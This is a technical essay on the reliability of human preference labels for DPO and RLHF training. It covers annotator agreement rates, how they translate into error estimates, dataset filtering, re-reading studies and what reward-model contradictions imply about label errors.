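Recent DPO experiments have produced conflicting results on how much it matters where the answers come from. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual models, trained EuroLLM-9B on answers from a smaller model, aya-3B. The gains reached at most 1.7 points, and many results were flat or slightly negative. EuroLLM-9B did better with its own answers in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the gap to the source of the answers rather than their quality, since aya-3B's answers had worked well for training aya-3B itself. But answers good enough to improve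 a 3-billion-parameter model may still be too weak to improve one three times its size by much.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, got mixed results when they trained three models on either existing answers from a public dataset or each model's own answers. The same small model, PairRM, labelled both sets, so the results don't depend on differences between annotators. The table shows each model's length-adjusted win rate against a set of reference answers.

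| Target model | Before training | After public answers | After its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3, the strongest of the three at the start, gained three times as much from its own answers as from the public ones. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from the public answers as from its own, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied examples to learn what people prefer, and benefits more from its own answers later.

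A simpler explanation is that a weak model's better answer may still be bad. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that improving the chosen answers helped consistently, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. They also proved that DPO doesn't raise the probability of a good answer that is missing from the data. The proof ignores how training on one answer affects similar ones, so real models are less limited. Still, if a model can't yet write a good recipe, paying annotators to compare two of its bad ones is an expensive way to teach it.

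Zephyr's second round of training supports both explanations. After a first round on public answers, a second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, while more public answers added only 3.0. Of the four orders that Sun and colleagues tried, public answers followed by the model's own gave the highest final win rate, 33.3%. A team with a model like Zephyr might therefore do best to start with existing pairs and save its annotation budget for the answers that the improved model writes.

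## How often annotators agree with each other and with themselves

Some labels will be wrong however a team spends its annotation budget. To estimate how many, researchers usually have two people judge the same pairs of answers and measure the agreement rate, which is the share of pairs where both pick the same answer. Two people choosing at random would agree on half the pairs, so an agreement rate of 50% means the labels carry no information.

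### Early figures

The best-known agreement rates come from projects between 2020 and 2022, when language models wrote much weaker answers than they do now. Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, hired to test whether the model would also please people who had not helped to train it, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Only the first group had passed a screening test for sensitivity to different people's preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. Such screening evidently doesn't guarantee higher agreement, although the two groups may have judged different pairs of answers.

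*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI study that used summaries of Reddit posts, also measured how often the researchers agreed. On summaries from one model, the hired labelers agreed with the researchers 77 ± 2% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time.

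The difficulty of the pair mattered more. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same RLHF-trained model, and on about 80% of the easiest, where a person had written one of the summaries. When they had discussed the pairs, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion can bring out a detail one person missed, but it can also lead someone to give in.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen its regular crowdworkers for their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges, and did not filter them by agreement. The crowdworkers also used their own idea of "helpful", which the researchers may not have shared. *Safe RLHF* (2023) suggests how much the criteria can affect agreement. Its crowdworkers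 agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

Agreement may also be lower just because people had more options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four texts, so two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

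### Recent figures

Expert annotators in one study agreed with each other no more often than InstructGPT's contractors did, though the experts had a harder task. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Any two of the experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was highest on law and regulation and lowest on the arts.

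Other recent studies allow ties, which makes their agreement rates look lower. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people in a graduate computer science course relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, with two people on each pair. The two annotators gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either choice. They chose opposite responses on the other 19%.

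About 20% of the individual verdicts were "no preference". These numbers imply that both people picked a side on about 69% of pairs and agreed on roughly 72% of those. That agreement rate is almost the same as the summarization labelers' rate, which also excludes pairs where either judge had no preference.

Ties can have a much larger effect. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two annotators comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict 44.0% of the time, but they picked opposite sides only 10% of the time. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples and all three differed on 8.29%, so any two agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

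### Why filtered datasets look so consistent

To compare tasks with different numbers of options, researchers often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 50%, so the experts' 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.428.

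Nvidia reports a weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. On Nvidia's preference scale, two "slightly better" labels that favor different answers are two points apart. So are a "slightly better" label and a "much better" label that favor the same answer. Weighted kappa penalizes both disagreements equally, although only the first would train a reward model in opposite directions. It can therefore be high even when many labels contradict each other about which answer is better.

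For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues measured a weighted kappa of 0.489 on the raw labels. Keeping the three closest labels and dropping pairs whose labels were widely spread raised it to 0.843, and dropping near-ties raised it to 0.878. Kappa rose because the filters removed disagreements, not because the annotators became more reliable.

A related Nvidia project, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), did improve the labelling itself, though it's hard to say by how much. People rated each answer separately, and the weighted kappa for helpfulness started at 0.465. It reached 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed outlying labels and annotators who often disagreed with others. Removing about another 10% of the samples brought it to 0.791. By the end, the team and its vendor had discarded about half of all the annotations.

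Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.890 for the 2025 dataset, again after filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) used the individual labels instead and found agreement of 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. These lower figures are a better guide to the reliability of labels bought from a single annotator.

### From agreement to an error rate

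Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability *e*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate *A* is:

A = (1 − e)² + e²

Expanding this gives 2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)². If annotators are right more often than wrong, then:

e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) ÷ 2

InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate gives an error rate of about 16% per annotator, and Anthropic's 63% gives about 25%. The error rate is more than half the disagreement rate because two annotators who make the same mistake still agree.

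The formula treats both judges as equally accurate. If Anthropic's researchers never made a mistake, every disagreement would be the crowdworker's error, and the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. If the researchers were wrong 10% of the time, the crowdworkers' rate would be about 34%. For the summarization study, by contrast, the same reasoning gives a higher error rate for the researchers (16%) than for the labelers (10%), though the margins of error are wide enough that the two rates could be equal.

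The formula also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If annotators instead mislabel 5% of the easy half of the pairs and 35% of the hard half, they agree 72.5% of the time, almost the same as before, but their average error rate is 20%. In the most extreme case, annotators are always right on 45% of the pairs and guess at random on the other 55%. They still agree about 72.6% of the time, with an average error rate of 27%.

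An agreement rate of 72.6% implies an error rate between 16% and 27% if every pair has a right answer and the annotators are equally accurate, judge independently, and are at least as likely to be right as wrong on each pair. The last condition fails when most annotators share a misconception. For example, if most of them trust links they haven't opened, they will agree on wrong answers.

A model can match an annotator's labels more often than another annotator does. In the study of research reports, experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which by the formula means they were wrong about 17% of the time. A perfect model would therefore match a single expert's label about 83% of the time, which is higher than the 71.4% that the study calls a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels.

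### What extra annotators buy

If annotators make independent mistakes, a second or third opinion will catch many of them. With an error rate of 16.4%, the chance that at least two of three annotators are wrong is:

3e²(1 − e) + e³ = 7.2%

All three judgements are right on 58.4% of pairs and all three are wrong on 0.4%. A team that keeps only unanimous pairs therefore keeps about 59% of the total, and fewer than 1% of those have the wrong label. Since every pair is judged three times, each kept pair requires 3 ÷ 0.59, or about 5.1, judgements. At the $2.50 per judgement assumed earlier, that is nearly $13 per kept pair before overhead.

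The table compares this with the example in which half the pairs are easy and half are hard.

| Rule | Pairs kept | Judgements per kept pair | Wrong labels if all pairs are equally hard | Wrong labels if half are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 100% | 1 | 16% | 20% |
| Two annotators, keep if they agree | 73% | 2.8 | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 3 | 7% | 14% |
| Three annotators, keep if unanimous | 59% | 5.1 | 0.7% | 3.7% |

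When errors cluster on hard pairs, extra annotators help less because they tend to be wrong about the same pairs. On a pair that 35% of people get wrong, a majority of three is still wrong 28% of the time. On a pair where people do no better than a coin toss, a majority vote doesn't help. A team can get the same majority with about 2.3 judgements per pair instead of three by calling in the third annotator only when the first two disagree.

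In the summarization study, taking the majority of three real labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Agreement should have risen to about 78% if all pairs were equally hard and the researchers made as many mistakes as the labelers, and to about 75% in the half-easy, half-hard example. In many of the disagreements, most people must therefore have favoured one side, although that doesn't prove the minority was wrong. The team usually bought only one label per pair so that it could label more pairs.

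Keeping only unanimous pairs also makes a dataset easier. In the example where half the pairs are hard, hard pairs make up only 27% of the unanimous ones. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) found a similar pattern when five people labelled each turn of a conversation. All five agreed on about 25% of the items, and a language-model judge matched the most common human label more often when more people had chosen it. A reward model tested only on unanimous pairs will therefore look more accurate than it is on the rest.

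### Different causes of the same agreement rate

These error rates all assume that every pair has a right answer. If some pairs don't, annotators could agree only 72.6% of the time without making any mistakes.

| Situation | Cause of disagreement | Agreement rate | Labels that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs, careless annotators | Each annotator guesses on a third of the pairs | 72.6% | 16% |
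| Careful annotators, different tastes | On every pair, 84% of people prefer one answer and 16% the other | 72.6% | 0% |
| Careful annotators, some toss-ups | On 55% of pairs, people have no settled preference | 72.6% | 0% |

Agreement limits the error rate only for someone who already knows how many pairs are ambiguous. Having an expert check the labels doesn't solve this problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who judges a share *q* of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. The annotator's agreement with an expert is:

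agreement with expert = (1 + q × c) ÷ 2

Here *c* measures how clear the pairs are and how closely the expert's preferences match the annotators'. It is 1 when everyone, including the expert, prefers the same answer on every pair, and falls towards zero as preferences on each pair approach an even split. Because the formula multiplies *q* by *c*, a careless annotator with clear pairs can get the same result as a careful annotator with ambiguous ones.

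Using three public datasets, Liu and colleagues calculated that an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to reliably tell careful annotators from less careful ones, even in the best case where the expert knows how popular each answer is. They point out that a company with the budget to check that many labels could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

One proposed way to tell unusual taste from guessing is to show annotators some of the same pairs twice. An annotator with unusual but stable tastes will often disagree with an expert but will usually repeat their own choices, while one who guesses will repeat them only half the time.

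### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often ten people agreed with themselves. They chose which of two answers they would rather receive, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had first called an answer "slightly better", and 74% in the other 46 comparisons.

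The sample is small, so the 68.0% figure could easily be ten points too high or too low. A person could also switch to "about the same" without reversing their choice. Still, each person was compared only with themselves, so differences between people can't explain these changes.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators compared pairs of answers directly and also scored each answer from 1 to 5, which let the researchers work out which answer the scores favoured. Their verdicts matched across the two formats 60% of the time, so changing the format altered about as many verdicts as changing the annotator. But the same person favoured opposite answers in only 12% of cases, compared with 19% for two different people. Few pairs caused serious disagreement in both formats, which suggests that ambiguity depends partly on how researchers ask the question.

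People can be much more consistent on other tasks. Annotators for *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw the same responses again much later and in reverse order, their ratings never changed by more than one point. A one-point change hardly matters for similarity, but on Nvidia's preference scale it can reverse which answer is labeled "slightly better".

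### Similar prompts and the 18.6% figure

Most datasets don't include repeated pairs, so Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated (*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). They counted two ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings of similar cases in two datasets. In PRISM, where people talked to language models and scored the replies, 136 of 683 similar cases (19.9%) were rated inconsistently. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, and 240 of 673 similar cases (35.7%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent in 56.4% of their own similar cases in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

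But annotators who seem inconsistent may have been scoring different prompts, or different answers to the same prompt. Of the 136 inconsistent cases in PRISM, 135 had the same prompt, but only 65 also had the same answer, and only 44 also had the same model. Some of these 44 are hard to defend, such as the annotator who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. However, the researchers selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so they don't show how often people change their minds about identical answers.

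An appendix reports a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, about 55% of nearly 44,000 similar cases. The rate is nearly the same whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. Much of the inconsistency therefore probably comes from something other than differences between the prompts, such as differences between the answers.

The 673 PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the pairs equivalent, but expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful in each of the other four. By the appendix's classification, annotators rated the expected prompt as more harmful in more than 100 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases. The equivalent pairs are a better test of consistency. Annotators rated the two prompts within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time.

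Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Here they measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random selections of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to range from harmless to harmful prompts, so an annotator who distinguished carefully between them could look inconsistent.

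To test the effect on labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, so the reported figure may combine them. Many of the prompts were borderline, and removing half the annotators at random might also have changed some labels.

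The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others would make the labels stricter. The ratings don't show whether stricter labels would be more accurate.

Repeating pairs is still a cheap way to check whether annotators agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. An annotator who keeps changing their choices may be careless, or may be comparing answers that are equally good. Repeats don't reveal consistent mistakes, because an annotator who wrongly believes that thick liquids are heavy will make the same mistake about oil both times.

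## How much disagreement is error: what close re-reading finds

An agreement rate shows how often two annotators differ, but not why. To find out, researchers have reread individual pairs of answers and asked whether the label makes sense.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that much of the variation in people's labels should be preserved (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). It counts a label as an error only if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as carelessness, a misread instruction or a software fault. By this definition, a label chosen by coin toss is an error even if it picks the better answer. But a preference dataset usually records the choice and not the reason, so anyone who re-reads it has to guess the reason.

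### 160 pairs from Anthropic's dataset

In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 80 random pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset and 80 from the harmlessness part. Three members of their lab, all familiar with the dataset, relabelled every pair and took notes on their reasons. They used their own idea of "better", as Anthropic's crowdworkers had, but they could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, which the crowdworkers could not. The majority view became the new label.

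The panel preferred the rejected answer in 25% of the pairs and called both answers bad in another 25%. It confirmed the original label on at most half of the pairs, and when it preferred one answer, it disagreed with the crowdworker at least a third of the time. With only 160 pairs, the true share of reversals could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%. Kappa among the panel members was 0.46, so three other people would probably have reversed somewhat different labels.

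Yeh and colleagues then looked for causes of unreliability in three groups of pairs: those the panel had reversed, those where it found both answers bad, and those on which its members disagreed. They sorted the causes into six types. The percentages below cover only the last two groups.

| Source | Example | Pairs with low agreement | Pairs with two bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabel | The chosen answer ignores a request for more ideas | 2% | 0% |
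| Subjective question | More places to visit in San Diego | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | A quick recommendation or a clarifying question | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds | Two weak answers about meeting people, one perhaps slightly better | 37% | 0% |
| Both answers harmful | Advice on burgling a neighbour | 0% | 39% |
| Both answers wrong or irrelevant | Neither answer understands a joke | 4% | 36% |

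Careful readers should agree with each other that a plain mislabel is wrong, so few mislabels will turn up among the pairs on which the readers disagree. The 2% therefore doesn't measure the share of labels that are wrong. Most plain mislabels should be among the 25% that the panel reversed, but the table has no column for those, so plain mistakes could explain most of that quarter or only a little of it.

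Different thresholds caused the most disagreement, partly because the panel had extra options. A strict reader calls two weak answers "both bad", while a lenient one calls the first slightly better. If both had to choose one answer, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, they might well choose the same one.

The example of a plain mislabel comes from a conversation about dating. The user says that board games are a great idea and asks, "Are there any others you'd recommend?" In the chosen answer, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to invent one, but doesn't name any games or activities. The rejected answer suggests activities such as dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh and colleagues are probably right that the rejected answer is better, but their discussion rewords the question to ask for "other activities", when the user may have wanted other board games.

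Their example of a subjective question has the opposite problem. The assistant has already recommended San Diego Zoo, and the user asks for more suggestions. The chosen answer offers Legoland and the zoo again, while the rejected one offers shopping and craft beer. Yeh and colleagues treat this as a matter of taste, but a stricter reader could call it a mistake to prefer the answer that repeats an earlier suggestion. If even the examples chosen to illustrate the categories are debatable, different readers could arrive at quite different percentages.

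### GPT-4 as the second reader

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, used GPT-4 to re-read far more of Anthropic's dataset. They asked it four times which answer in each pair was better. A pair counted as "same" if GPT-4 picked the originally chosen answer at least three times, "opposite" if it picked the rejected answer at least three times, and "vague" if it picked each answer twice.

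Of 76,256 training pairs, 68% were "same", 27% were "opposite" and 3% were "vague". The cleaned dataset, CHH-RLHF, keeps the "same" and "opposite" pairs. It leaves out the vague pairs and those with a toxic chosen answer, an empty answer or two identical answers, which together make up just under 5% of the total.

The 27% is close to the share that the human panel reversed, but GPT-4 can be wrong too. Of the pairs that the cleaned dataset keeps, the crowdworkers were wrong on 29% if GPT-4 was always right, and on about 17% if the two made independent mistakes at the same rate.

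Asking GPT-4 four times reduces random variation but not consistent bias. The prompt always listed the originally chosen answer first, so any tendency to favour the first or second answer would have changed the count. GPT-4 also had to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the crowdworkers in the helpfulness part had picked the more helpful reply. Some of the "opposite" pairs may therefore reflect different criteria.

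The results also varied widely between test sets. Among pairs on which GPT-4 reached a verdict, it contradicted 24% of the labels in the basic helpfulness set but 45% in the set with answers from later, regularly updated models. Random choices would produce about 50% disagreement. The later answers may have been closer in quality, as they were at Meta, but the count doesn't establish whether the crowdworkers, GPT-4 or both were close to guessing. In the harmlessness set, 39% of the pairs counted as toxic, which supports the panel's finding that many crowdworkers had to choose between two bad answers.

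Researchers can also annotate a sample by hand and train a classifier to label the rest. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the same dataset, used hand annotations of 10% of the harmlessness data to train a small classifier. The classifier was right for 81% of the harmful cases and 79% of the unhelpful ones, but only 52% of the acceptable ones. The audit attributes this to how much "acceptable" depends on context.

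### Reasons on both sides

When each pair has several labels, researchers can study why the original annotators disagreed. *Diverging Preferences* did this for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000. A pair counted as diverging if annotators favoured different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it.

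The researchers drew up a list of ten causes by reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each to check whether they assigned the same causes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
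| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Some people want a list of factors to consider and others want a quick answer, so they can prefer different responses without either group making a mistake.

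*Diverging Preferences* argues that treating such splits as noise damages the reward model. Developers usually train on the majority's choice, and the paper found that the resulting reward models preferred one answer about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed. A target model trained with those scores learns to favor one side's preferences. The researchers also trained reward models on every individual label to predict a range of scores instead of a single one. These models were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

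This is a strong argument against assuming that the minority is wrong, but it is weaker as an estimate of how often annotators are wrong. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites the study as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. However, the "errors" in the table are errors in the answers, such as invented facts. An annotator who overlooked an invented fact made a mistake, while one who noticed it and thought it unimportant had a different standard for how serious an error must be to matter.

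The other categories may also contain mistakes, because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers and labels. If a bored annotator clicks the longer answer at random, the label looks the same as one from an annotator who prefers detail. The researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6 for both datasets.

Annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, reviewed their own disagreements and sorted them into errors, differing interpretations and labels that could all be correct at once. Before the review, they gave identical answers on between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible labels, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that both sides recognized as valid.

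*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, used for the VariErrNLI dataset. Four annotators labelled about 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably an error if its annotator no longer accepts the explanation, and probably reflects a real difference in judgement if both the annotator and others accept it. Neither dataset contains preference pairs, but a company could apply the same procedure to its own pairs if it paid for a written reason and at least one more judgement per label.

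### Mistakes that annotators share

Disagreement does not reveal a false statement that every annotator misses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes such misses more likely. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer in different styles, including a cautious and an authoritative one. Crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked 300 answers carefully themselves. The table shows how many answers the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

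| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in authoritative ones. The 300 answers covered five styles, or about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their labels. They may have been stricter than the crowdworkers, but judging facts leaves less room for personal standards than judging style.

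Hosking and colleagues collected ratings of single answers rather than choices between two, but their findings bear on preference pairs too. In a separate experiment, a refusal lowered an answer's overall rating far more than a factual error did. Ratings of quality also rose with ratings of assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may just sound more confident. Three annotators could easily all prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and a team that keeps only unanimous pairs would keep that mistake.

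Few studies of this kind cover professional annotators working on a company's own data. An exception is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which looked for missed problems in the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out errors in answers, mainly in computer code. They ran it on many answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism available.

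In 24% of these reviews, the contractor decided the criticism had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second contractors who looked at "flawless" answers without any criticism gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

The 24% refers only to answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% refers to "flawless" answers in general, so CriticGPT did not necessarily help people find four times as many errors. If it reported problems in a quarter of the answers, answers with serious problems would make up 6% of the total, no more than a second reader found unaided. If it reported problems in nearly all of them, the share would be close to 24%.

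CriticGPT also sometimes invents problems, and McAleese and colleagues warn that this could lead people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The contractors in this test rejected the criticism or thought it minor in three-quarters of the reviews, so they didn't simply defer to it. An answer with a serious flaw may still have been the better one in its pair.

More time doesn't guarantee that people will find the errors. In another test, contractors reviewed code into which other contractors had inserted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example, yet they caught far fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the brevity of the reviews, and then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular software libraries. At the $120 an hour advertised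 for software engineers, a 50-minute review costs $100. An annotator who spends five minutes on a pair of programs is likely to miss even more bugs.

### A mistake, a piece of evidence or a vote

Suppose three annotators compare two wedding toasts. Two choose the one with a joke about the groom's former girlfriends, and the third chooses the plainer one. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) argues that how a developer should treat the third label depends on the annotators' role, which developers rarely spell out.

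Annotators may be there to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The third label is then wrong if the designers would have chosen the joke, and they can overrule it. The best argument for this view is that a company has to answer for how its product talks to people, so it should decide the tone. The view also gives "error" a definite meaning, since asking the designers can settle any dispute. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took roughly this position and wrote that it was aligning the model to its own researchers' preferences. But designers often disagree among themselves, as OpenAI's researchers did in the summarization study.

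Coyne's second model treats labels as evidence about something the designers don't already know. Under this model, a team that overrules every surprising label throws away the information it paid for. One pharmacist's label may be better evidence about whether a dose of medicine is correct than the labels of two confident amateurs. But when the question is whether people would find a joke offensive, a two-to-one split is the finding, and a majority vote would hide it. Coyne places Anthropic's early work under this model because it relied on the wisdom of the crowd. Hosking and colleagues' results show that a crowd can be poor evidence about facts when it trusts a confident tone.

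Annotators could also have the authority to decide, as a legislature does. The case for this is strongest on questions where reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. No expert can settle such a question for everyone, and a few employees of one company have no obvious right to. The third label is then a legitimate vote that can lose, but the designers should not correct it or dismiss the annotator for being in the minority.

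Coyne accepts that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. OpenAI's contractors, who were screened partly for agreement with the researchers, would not qualify.

A label counted as a vote should also express an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered survey questions without having a view, or made one up on the spot. They argue that developers should check whether labels express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that the same person may judge differently as their state changes during the work. If the third annotator would have found the joke funny an hour earlier, their label is hard to defend as a considered vote, but it isn't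 a simple mistake either.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and giving annotators a suitable role for each. Designers would decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge would judge facts, a sample of the community would show what it finds offensive, and a representative group would decide how to handle political controversies. Someone cleaning the data could then confidently correct factual errors, such as a wrong dose, without changing the votes on political questions.

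Most preference datasets have only one overall verdict per annotator for each pair of responses. If the response with the better tone gives a wrong dose, an annotator who misses the error and one who notices it but cares more about tone will give the same label.

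## What follows when a reward model contradicts a label

When a pair has a negative reward margin, the reward model and the annotator disagree about which answer is better. If one answer really is better, either the label or the reward model is wrong, but not both.

Which is more likely depends on how often each of them is wrong. Let *e* be the error rate of the labels and *q* the share of pairs on which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Suppose for now that their mistakes are independent. A contradiction occurs when the label is wrong and the reward model is right, which has probability *qe*, or when the label is right and the reward model is wrong, which has probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*). This gives:

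contradiction rate = qe + (1 − q)(1 − e)

share of contradictions that are label errors = qe ÷ contradiction rate

The table uses an error rate of 16.4%, the low-end estimate from InstructGPT's agreement rate.

| Pairs the reward model truly gets right | Contradictions | Label errors among the contradictions | Label errors among the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 37% | 6% |
| 85% | 26% | 53% | 3% |
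| 95% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

If annotators mislabel 164 of 1,000 pairs, a reward model that is right 85% of the time contradicts 139 of the wrong labels and 125 of the 836 correct ones. Someone who re-read all the contradictions would side with the annotator almost half the time, and would miss the 25 wrong labels that the reward model agrees with.

The contradiction rate therefore doesn't measure how often the labels are wrong. In the table, contradictions fall from 33% to 20% of pairs while the labels stay the same. A contradiction rate of 26.5% could come from perfect labels and a reward model that is wrong 26.5% of the time, or the reverse.

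The formula also implies that a contradiction is more likely to be a label error than a reward-model error only if the reward model is more accurate than the annotators (*q* > 1 − *e*).

### The cap on measured accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it agrees with human labels, which is one minus the contradiction rate:

measured accuracy = e + q(1 − 2e)

When 16.4% of labels are wrong, a reward model that is right 85% of the time agrees with only about 73.5% of them. A perfect one agrees with 83.6%, because it disagrees with every wrong label. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this limit for classifiers. If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, the highest possible accuracy against noisy labels is one minus the error rate, and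 only a perfect classifier reaches it. A model can still score 100% on the pairs it was trained on by memorizing their labels.

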